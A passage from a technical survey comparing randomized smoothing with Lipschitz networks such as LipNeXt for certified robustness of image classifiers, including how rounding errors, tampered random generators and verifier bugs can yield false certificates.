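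Even with this loss, smoothing was once clearly ahead at 2/255. In 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, by Hadi Salman and colleagues, trained smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples and reported a certified accuracy of about 68% on CIFAR-10 by converting from an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The best single network with a deterministic proof in its comparison reached about 54%. The 68% figure is the approximate certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier g, and it benefited from extra training data.

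The deterministic figure has since risen to 66%, which removes most of that lead. The diffusion wrapper's 63.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at 2/255, because 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43. The two approaches are now close at 2/255, and the remaining differences depend partly on training data.

### Limits on smoothing in high dimension

For Gaussian noise, the factor √d is unavoidable when the certificate uses only the vote shares. The worst-case classifier f is a half-space whose boundary can face a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, the point farthest from its center, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. To keep this radius fixed as d increases with image size, σ has to grow in proportion to √d.

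Three papers from 2020 asked whether a different noise distribution could avoid this, and all found that it can't, under somewhat different assumptions.

- Blum and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, assume that the noise must give a guarantee for every possible base classifier. They prove that its typical size must then be at least proportional to ε√d in almost every pixel.
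- Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume independent, identically distributed noise in every coordinate and a certificate based on the class probabilities. For a fixed noise level, the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.
- Yang and colleagues, whose uniform noise was the earlier standard for ℓ1 certificates, allow noise of other shapes but assume that the certificate uses only how often each label appears. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* they show that useful certified accuracy is then impossible beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d when d is large.

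These results don't restrict methods that use more than the labels, such as the slope of the vote share or the network's weights. They therefore don't apply to deterministic verifiers, which use the weights, though these verifiers have other difficulties with large networks.

The limits also concern how much noise is needed, not whether a classifier can still recognize images with that much noise. With 100,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes a σ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet, which is more than three times the range from black to white. But a larger picture also has more pixels to average over. With the two-by-two averaging described earlier, doubling the width and height doubles both the ℓ2 radius and √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Such averaging destroys fine detail in real photographs, so whether the radius holds up for them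 depends on how much of that detail the classifier needs.

On ImageNet, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, and covering 2/255 takes 3.04. At slightly smaller radii, the best specially trained smoothed classifiers had approximate certified accuracies of 39.8% (radius 1.5) and 23.4% (radius 3.0). The best deterministic result of Kaulen and colleagues at 1/255 is 30.7%, on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of 1,000 and much smaller images. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet takes an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, four times the largest radius in the smoothing results.

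## A billion-parameter Lipschitz network compared with smoothing

Lipschitz networks give deterministic certificates in the ℓ2 norm, which Gaussian smoothing also uses, so one can compare their radii directly. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these as the two leading approaches for ℓ2 changes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet. But in *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certify ImageNet photographs deterministically with a two-billion-parameter network.

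### From a margin to a radius

A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If a network that outputs a list of class scores has L = 1, changing the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 changes the list by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.3.

Suppose such a network gives "hummingbird" a score of 1.9 and the runner-up 0.5, a margin of 1.4. The shortest movement that closes the gap lowers the leading score by 0.7 and raises the runner-up by 0.7, and its length is √(0.49 + 0.49) = 0.99. No change to the photograph shorter than 0.99 can therefore change the answer. Brau and colleagues give the general formula for the ℓ2 norm:

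R = margin/(√2 · L).

Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and one division. It requires no search over cases, because the Lipschitz bound L holds for all inputs.

The formula can understate the true radius. The earlier classifier, which labels a point "yes" when 3a + 4b − 5 is positive, has a true radius of 1 at (2, 1). If its "yes" score is 3a + 4b − 5 and its "no" score is always 0, then L = 5 and the margin is 5. The formula gives only 0.71 because it allows for a rise in the "no" score, which can't happen here. If the "yes" score is instead (3a + 4b − 5)/2 and the "no" score is −(3a + 4b − 5)/2, the labels and the margin stay the same, but L drops to 3.54 and the formula gives exactly 1.

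A large margin does not imply a large certified radius unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, but its certified radius is 0.24.

### Keeping the constant at 1

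A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For an ordinary network, this product is far too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.5, the product is about 430,000, and the formula would divide every margin by that number.

The true constant can be much smaller than the product. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. This is why Cohen and colleagues dismissed such bounds as very loose on expressive networks.

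Orthogonal matrices remove this slack. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing the distances between them, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The constant remains 1 when any number of these matrices are applied in a row. LipNeXt has 32 blocks, each with two 5,792 by 5,792 orthogonal matrices, which adds up to about 2.1 billion parameters.

The other parts of the network must not magnify distances either. Between the matrix multiplications, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels, and taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. It can move them closer together, as it does with 1 and −1, so the scores may change less than the bound allows.

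The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Without the shifts, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt does not use attention, the central operation of transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

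Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take the most computation. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each matrix, and the sum is no longer orthogonal. Many earlier methods trained an unconstrained matrix and computed an orthogonal one from it at every step. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. The exact formula for the rotation is an infinite sum, but for such small steps the first few terms give nearly the same result. To stop errors from building up, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

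A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes the certificates valid but does not ensure that they are large. The training loss therefore encourages a wide margin over the rival classes, and the width depends on the radius the network is meant to certify. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for a radius of 1 and another for 36/255, or about 0.14.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz function

Smoothing also produces scores with a known Lipschitz constant, whatever the base classifier f is. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to some class, and let z(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)), for shares strictly between 0 and 1. The half-space argument behind Theorem 1 limits how far this share can fall when the input shifts by δ:

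p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(z(x) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The argument works for every class, not only the leading one. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

z(x + δ) ≥ z(x) − ‖δ‖/σ.

Starting from x + δ and shifting back to x gives the same inequality with the two points exchanged:

z(x) ≥ z(x + δ) − ‖δ‖/σ.

Together they show that z(x) and z(x + δ) differ by at most ‖δ‖/σ. So z has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

Brau and colleagues use this fact to derive the smoothing radius as a margin certificate. The margin is now z_A − z_B, the difference between the values for the leading class and the runner-up. Each value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the margin shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. The answer therefore can't change within

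(z_A − z_B)/(2/σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is the radius in Theorem 1. The formula for Lipschitz networks gives the same result. The pair (z_A, z_B) has a constant of at most √2/σ, and multiplying by √2 gives 2/σ.

The raw vote share also has a Lipschitz constant, about 0.4/σ, but using it directly would give the hummingbird a radius of only 0.61 instead of 1.145. The share can fall at that rate only near one half, where the bell curve is highest. Near 99% it falls much more slowly, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this.

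Multiplying z by σ gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1, like LipNeXt's scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues write their bounds in this form, so the bounds for a shift of length r are the score plus r and the score minus r.

Both methods issue margin certificates. LipNeXt's architecture sets its Lipschitz constant, and one run of the network computes the margin. Smoothing gets its constant from the noise and has to estimate the margin from a sample, which is the only reason for the failure probability α. Smoothing works with any network f, but f has to classify very noisy images, whereas LipNeXt classifies clean images but has to satisfy the Lipschitz constraint in every layer.

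The Lipschitz form of the proof also allows σ to vary by input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses one smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, to choose σ for the input, and a second to label the input using that σ. Within the radius where the choice of σ provably stays the same, the second classifier has a single σ, so the usual 1/σ bound applies. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. Giving each certificate a failure probability of α/2 keeps the total at most α.

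### A comparison from 2019

Before deterministic certificates worked on ImageNet, researchers had to compare them with smoothing on smaller images. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three deterministic methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The strongest of the three came from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong and colleagues, 2018), which trained networks to minimise a provable bound on their worst-case loss. Another was a Lipschitz method by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

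Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the largest network that Wong and colleagues had released, a small ResNet. When smoothing used the same architecture for its base classifier, it certified more images at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer ResNet, it certified more at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute the result to Wong and colleagues' training method, which constrains a network so strongly that many of its weights become zero, whereas smoothing leaves the base classifier unconstrained.

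The paper's graph shows certified accuracy for the deterministic networks but approximate certified accuracy for smoothing. Correcting for the approximation changes the smoothing results by only about 0.2 percentage points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### The accuracies now

Several smoothing results are newer than those of Cohen and colleagues. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) combined the denoiser and the classifier in a single network of 177 million parameters. They first trained it to represent a picture in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it on labelled noisy pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives results for its own system and for the diffusion wrapper of Carlini and colleagues at fixed noise levels.

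The table lists these results alongside LipNeXt's. "Clean" is the share of unaltered pictures that the same classifier labels correctly. The smoothing figures are approximate certified accuracies with α = 0.001.

| Pictures | Classifier | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
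| ImageNet | Smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed single network from 2025, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 68.2% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed diffusion wrapper, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed wrapper, σ chosen for each input | 1.0 | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt with generated training images | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
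| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt with generated training images | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed single network from 2025, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed single network from 2025, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 83.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed diffusion wrapper, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |

On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead of LipNeXt. At radius 1, the best smoothed classifiers certify more than twice as many photographs, and even the 2019 result is 15 points higher. The papers give no smoothing result at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), where LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of photographs. But Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5, and those certificates also hold at any smaller radius, so smoothing is ahead there too.

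LipNeXt is still a large advance among Lipschitz networks. At radius 1, the earlier LiResNet had 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy. The progress at 36/255 is smaller. Hu and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points over earlier work, but their table lists BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network, at 40.7% after training with generated images. LipNeXt beats that result by half a point, though it used no generated images on ImageNet.

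On CIFAR-10, which network does better depends on the radius. With generated training images, LipNeXt correctly classifies 9 percentage points more of the unaltered images than the smoothed network of Lei and colleagues. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. The smoothed network certifies between 73.4%, its result at radius 0.25, and 83.6%, its accuracy on unaltered images, so either could be ahead. At radius 0.42, the smoothed network leads, since it certifies 61.4% even at radius 0.5.

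### Differences other than the method

Some of these figures depend on how much data the networks were trained on. The diffusion wrapper combines two large pretrained models, while LipNeXt used nothing comparable on ImageNet. This difference doesn't explain the gap at radius 1, because Lei and colleagues trained their network on ImageNet alone and certified nearly as many photographs as the wrapper.

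The choice of pretrained model can also reverse a ranking. Lei and colleagues report that their network beats the diffusion wrapper at every radius, with 51.2% against 41.4% at radius 1. But they ran the wrapper with a classifier that labels 81.35% of clean photographs correctly. With the stronger BEiT classifier, the wrapper reaches 52.4%.

On CIFAR-10, adding generated images to the training set raised the certified accuracy of Hu and colleagues' 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Lei and colleagues did not report using generated images, and LipNeXt trained without such images is at least 18 points behind their network at radius 0.42.

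The test sets differ in size too. Lei and colleagues certified 500 images from each dataset, which gives their ImageNet figure at radius 1 a margin of error of about 4.4 points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used 250 images, for which the margin can exceed 6 points. These margins are too small to explain a 29-point gap on ImageNet, but large enough to make the ranking of the smoothing methods uncertain. Certifying a Lipschitz network on a whole test set takes no more runs of the network than measuring its ordinary accuracy.

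Researchers also tune a classifier to each radius, so the best figures in the main ImageNet table of Lei and colleagues, as in the 2019 results, come from different classifiers. The 77.4% at radius zero comes from the network with σ = 0.25, which can't certify any photograph at radius 1. LipNeXt has a similar limitation because it uses a separate network for each radius. The network that certifies 22.4% of photographs at radius 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate on clean photographs than the network for 36/255.

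*Dual Randomized Smoothing* is the only system in the table that adapts its noise to the input, so one classifier can handle both small and large radii. But on ImageNet, the ordinary wrapper with σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images at every listed radius up to 1.5. The adaptive system was ahead only at radius 2.0, where it certified 17.0% of images and the fixed-noise wrapper certified none. Its reported gains of 9% to 17% are relative improvements over an earlier adaptive method.

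The largest difference is in computation. LipNeXt needs one run per certificate. Lei and colleagues' larger network, using 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, took 1 minute and 41 seconds per photograph on one A800 graphics card. At that speed, all 50,000 validation photographs would take 58 days. Their 90-million-parameter network, using 10,000 copies, took 6 seconds per photograph and would take about three and a half days for all of them. It still certified 45.2% at radius 1.

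Making LipNeXt larger seems unlikely to close the accuracy gap by itself. Doubling it from one billion parameters to two raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%. If every further doubling added 1.3 points, it would take 12 more to reach the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019, and 23 to reach 51.2%. Lei and colleagues gained 5.6 points by roughly doubling their network. More data may help LipNeXt more than size, as it did on CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues plan to train on large collections of captioned images. No theorem shows that the gap must remain. Some families of networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function that obeys the same limit, although Brau and colleagues note that the proofs cover only functions with a single output.

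### Whether a certificate has to be absolute

Hu and colleagues object to an error rate of even 0.1% where guarantees must be absolute, and they argue that reducing it would take significantly more noisy copies of the input.

If "absolute" means a failure probability of zero, sampling can't meet the requirement at any α. This could matter when a certificate is one step in a formal proof about a larger system and the proof doesn't allow for probabilities. But the user can lower α from 0.1%, and doing so reduces the radius only slightly, as the hummingbird example showed.

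Lowering α to one in a billion also reduces certified accuracy only slightly. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, certifying a radius of 1 requires about 97,870 votes for the leading class at α = 0.001, and about 98,000 at one in a billion. The stricter limit therefore removes only photographs whose certified radius was between 1.00 and about 1.013. The certified accuracy of Lei and colleagues' network falls from 51.2% at radius 1 to 40.0% at 1.5. If it falls evenly in between, the stricter α lowers certified accuracy at radius 1 by about 0.3 percentage points, with no additional copies.

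Switching to LipNeXt to remove that last one-in-a-billion chance costs far more on ImageNet. Consider a million photographs like those in the test set, with a required radius of 1:

- The smoothed network would give about 509,000 of them a correct label and a certificate. The expected number of false certificates would be at most 0.001.
- LipNeXt would give about 224,000 of them a correct label and a certificate, and none of the certificates would be false.
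- On unaltered photographs, the smoothed network would fail to give a correct answer for about 318,000, and LipNeXt would mislabel about 590,000.

A security-critical system can also fail because the classifier is wrong, which a certificate doesn't prevent. The objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer LipNeXt for ImageNet at this radius, unless the requirement excludes any positive probability of a false certificate.

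On CIFAR-10, by contrast, LipNeXt with generated training images has higher clean accuracy than smoothing and certifies a similar share of images at small radii. At those radii, a user gives up little or nothing to get a certificate without a failure probability.

Hu and colleagues' objection to the computation smoothing requires is stronger than their objection to α. LipNeXt produces a certificate along with its answer, so a user can have one for every image as it arrives. In Lei and colleagues' fastest ImageNet result, smoothing still takes 6 seconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that must react to each video frame.

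## Certificates made false by computer arithmetic

The claim that none of LipNeXt's certificates is false assumes exact real arithmetic, as does the proof that a run of CERTIFY issues a false certificate with probability at most α. But programs round almost every result, and some contain bugs. Researchers have used rounding errors and bugs to obtain false certificates from both deterministic verifiers and smoothing. Most of their examples need unusual inputs or purpose-built networks, but in two of them nearly every certificate in a test set is false.

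### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision, and round the result of every operation to fit. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In double precision, a program that works from left to right gets 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. If the program subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 2020, it gets 2020.

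A network's score is a sum of many products, rounded along the way, so its last digits depend on the order of addition, which varies with the software library and the processor. A verifier also rounds its own calculations, and usually treats the network as if it didn't round. Its proof can therefore be false if rounding makes its bound slightly too high, or if the deployed network computes something slightly different from the network it analysed.

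### Proofs that fail at the edge of the ball

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial optimiser. They trained two small networks on adversarial examples, the usual way to train robust networks. They then darkened 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10 until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on each one. At that point the smallest margin in the ball is barely above zero, and a rounding error can push it below zero.

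PyTorch, the library that ran the networks, can compute a convolution in several ways. Jia and Rinard tried five of them and found misclassified inputs inside the verified ball in 82 of 320 cases. The table gives the number of images, out of 32, for which the proof was false.

| How PyTorch computes the convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
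| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Every row uses the same weights and differs only in its arithmetic. The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust and none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose enough that it stops certifying well before rounding matters. But Jia and Rinard also built a network whose answer depends on a score difference of 10⁻⁷, and CROWN still issued a false proof for it. Verifiers often merge consecutive layers to save time, and the merged weights don't reproduce the network's rounding.

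Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, kept the original MNIST images and chose the radius instead. They moved each image in tiny steps until the network's answer changed, then ran a verifier to check whether the network was robust at exactly that distance. A verifier based on the same kind of optimiser wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) on an ordinary small network. β-CROWN, whose method is part of α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) on a network with a single hidden unit.

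Some of these violations may come from measuring the distance, which the software also rounds. Jin and colleagues separated the two effects only for linear classifiers. For classifiers with random weights, about half of their attempts succeeded when ordinary software measured the perturbation, but only about 5% did when they used a guaranteed upper bound on its length. For linear classifiers trained on digits, the highest success rate fell from 23.2% to 0.16%. The violations can also be extremely small. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the perturbation measured 333.6087764918924.

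These percentages are error rates on questions chosen to be as close as possible, so they are weak evidence of how often certificates at a fixed radius are false. Suppose the true radii of a million images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding makes the verifier overstate each by a millionth. At a radius of 0.5, about one image would get a false certificate.

### A network built around a rounding error

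The network's designer can make the violation as large as they like. Zombori and colleagues built a unit that adds a huge number, subtracts the same number and adds 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last, so the unit outputs 1. In the optimiser's calculation the 1 disappears, as 2020 did above, and the unit outputs 0. The unit is a switch that is always off in the verifier's model but can be on in the real network. MIPVerify reached the wrong conclusion in every test of the basic design, with each of three optimisers.

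They then added the switch to a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch changes the classifier's answer to the next digit. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can always turn the switch on, which makes 100% of the test images vulnerable. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% were vulnerable, the same figure as without the switch, so its robustness proofs were false for about 95.6% of the test images.

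The huge weights would make an inspector suspicious, but Zombori and colleagues showed that a designer can spread them over 20 or 50 layers so that no single weight stands out. Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge numbers then no longer cancel exactly, and the switch doesn't depend on the lost 1. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The random change permanently disables the switch in about half of attempts. In one case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify exposed it for 98.3% of the test images. An authority could therefore approve the altered network in place of the original. The defence adds almost no overhead, but it only stops this particular construction, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist.

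### Sound arithmetic for deterministic proofs

The general repair is outward rounding, which replaces each number with an interval whose lower end is rounded down and upper end is rounded up. On a machine with three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The exact result always lies inside the interval, so the lower end of the final interval is a valid radius. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of their random linear classifiers this way, the success rate of their attack fell to 0%. They left neural networks to future work.

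Subtracting a small fixed amount from each radius is simpler but doesn't give a guarantee. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the rounding error in the radius reaches about 1,000. This error is small relative to the radius, which is above 10¹⁶, but the relative error can also be enormous when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, as the sum with 10²⁰ shows.

Outward rounding suits verifiers that propagate bounds, and Jia and Rinard note that some already use it. It is harder to apply in verifiers that rely on an optimiser. Some optimisers calculate with exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard knew of no one using them on neural networks and expected them to be too slow. They considered an optimiser with outward rounding more practical.

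Even then, the bounds must cover rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network. A proof that accounts for rounding in ordinary matrix multiplication may not hold for the Winograd method or for a chip that computes with fewer digits, so Jia and Rinard ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. On parallel hardware, the order of addition can change from one run to the next, and Zombori and colleagues point out that the proof must then hold for every possible order.

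A third approach removes the mismatch by restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with any rounding error, the program can round each result back to the exact value. But researchers know much less about training robust networks of this kind.

Certificates for Lipschitz networks are easier to correct for rounding error. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) puts this error at around 10⁻⁸ per layer in single precision. Layers that don't magnify distances don't magnify the error either, so a program can track it and reduce the radius accordingly. Stored matrices are also never perfectly orthogonal because of rounding. If each of LipNeXt's 64 large matrices stretched distances by one part in a million, the Lipschitz constant would be at most 1.000064, and a radius of 1 would shrink by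 about 0.00006.

### Noise that leaves a trace

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby pictures. Because of this overlap, a noisy copy often doesn't contain enough information for the base classifier f to identify which picture it came from. Voráček and Hein found that rounding can add that information.

On a computer that keeps two significant digits, adding noise of −9.1 to 9.7 gives 0.6, and adding noise of −9.2 gives 0.5. The computer can't store any noise value between these two, so no noisy copy of 9.7 is 0.55. A noisy copy of 0.2 can be 0.55, because the computer can store noise of 0.35. The last digit of a noisy value therefore carries information about the original value.

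Voráček and Hein wrote a one-line classifier that tests whether a number could be a noisy copy of 210/255, or about 0.82. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the vote at 0.82 is unanimous, and the usual Clopper–Pearson bound gives a radius of 1.91. Zero is only 0.82 away, but just 46% of its noisy copies get that class, so the smoothed classifier gives the other answer there and the certificate is false. The error is not due to chance in the sampling. If the vote stayed unanimous with a million copies, the false radius would grow to 2.17.

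Computer arithmetic leaves a small trace of the original in each noisy value, and these traces add up across a picture. For most brightness levels, Voráček and Hein found another level, at most two steps away, that could not have produced at least 1% of the first level's noisy values. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture are changed to such levels, the probability that the altered picture could have produced a given noisy copy of the original is only about 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or two in ten million. The two pictures therefore have almost no noisy copies in common, although Theorem 1 assumes that their noise distributions overlap almost completely.

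They used this to build a classifier for the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images from each of two groups of classes. CERTIFY gave all 1,000 images a correct label and an ℓ2 radius of 3 at α = 0.001, but every certificate was false because each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Sampling error alone would produce at most one false certificate on average among 1,000 images.

The classifier is designed to recognise the test images, and Voráček and Hein compare it to the software that let diesel cars pass emissions tests. A company that knew the test set could add such a component to a normal network. Voráček and Hein found no sign of the problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 copies each, ordinary smoothing and their repaired version gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other at every radius. This agreement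 is reassuring but doesn't prove that the ordinary certificates are true.

Jin and colleagues had earlier reported false smoothing certificates for an ordinary network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. At their highest noise level, they changed the answer inside the certified radius for 21.1% of certified images with 100 noisy copies and for 4.8% with 10,000. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They object that the experiment treated a bare majority in the sample as g's answer and tried up to 1,000 altered versions of each image, so some wrong majorities would occur by chance. The drop from 21.1% to 4.8% supports their objection, because more copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability.

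### Noise in whole brightness levels

The obvious repair is to round each noisy copy to a coarse grid before passing it to f, which erases the trailing digits. Voráček and Hein calculate that this nearly works for CIFAR-10, but that in about 14% of ImageNet copies at least one value would lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny error could move it across. The program that generates the Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors.

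Their solution is to skip the decimal values. The program calculates in advance, to as many digits as necessary, how likely Gaussian noise is to move a value by each whole number of brightness levels. It then draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding shift, so the noisy copy consists of whole levels from the start. This is mathematically the same as adding exact Gaussian noise and then rounding. The rounding step therefore becomes part of f, and Theorem 1 applies because it allows any f.

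The certificate then applies to the smoothed version of the network with the rounding step, so the deployed program has to include this step too. With the repair, the one-line classifier gets a radius of only 0.6, which is correct because the other answer is 0.82 away.

Preparing the lookup table takes four to six minutes. After that, the time per image depends on whether all the images share the same noise. The accompanying table lists these times for one graphics card.

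| Images | Ordinary noise | Whole levels, shared noise | Whole levels, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

With shared noise, the repair adds almost no running time, but Theorem 6 no longer applies to the test set because it requires independent runs. Making the runs independent slows certification by a factor of three on CIFAR-10 and fifteen on ImageNet, at least with this implementation.

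The method needs inputs that are whole levels. For other inputs, one can certify the nearest point on a fine grid and subtract the distance to that point from the certified radius. With a grid step of 0.001 and 3,072 values, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028.

### An altered random number generator

The repair assumes a source of fair coin flips. Programs normally use a pseudorandom generator, which computes a long sequence of numbers from a short seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, 2023) studied what happens if an attacker tampers with the generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The noise is then no longer Gaussian, and the vote share no longer corresponds to the radius the formula gives.

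Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies of each image and α = 0.001. In the most extreme version, all the noise was positive. Among images that kept the same class, the radius more than doubled for 18%, and the largest increase was a factor of 81. No radius can exceed 0.80 at these settings, so the radius that grew by a factor of 81 must have been below 0.01 originally. Dahiya and colleagues did not report searching the enlarged balls for adversarial examples. They rely on an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius. A radius computed with the altered noise is therefore unproven, but it may still be true.

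Milder changes were harder to notice. One made only some of the negative noise positive but more than doubled the radius for 5% of the images. The randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, detected it in sequences of a million bits but not in sequences of 100 bits, the minimum NIST recommends for the relevant tests. Another change, which more than doubled the radius for 4% of the images, also passed a test of whether 5,000 draws followed a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues recommend several tests of the Gaussian noise itself, with about 100,000 draws. Running the NIST tests takes hours, so a program can't repeat them for every certificate.

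These attacks require access to the victim's software. The paper notes a precedent in which the US National Security Agency had a weakened random number generator built into commercial encryption software. Deterministic verification avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on random noise.

### Faults in the verifier's code

Even a verifier with a sound method can have bugs. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, a yearly verification contest, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) use this case in *SoundnessBench* to show that a false proof may go unnoticed in such contests if no competitor can find a counterexample.

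They therefore built test problems with known answers. For each problem, they chose a point in the ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network resist attacks elsewhere, so that a verifier's preliminary attack would not find the planted point. They discarded problems a stronger attack could solve and mixed in ordinary ones, so that developers could not assume every proof was wrong. The resulting 26 networks, with 206 hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

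VNN-COMP now includes a version of this benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every problem in it had a counterexample in 2025, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. Ladner and colleagues list an additional residual network for 2026. But the contest version contains only simple operations, such as convolutions and ReLU units, so it doesn't test the code that handles transformers and can't show whether ACT's 200 transformer proofs are sound.

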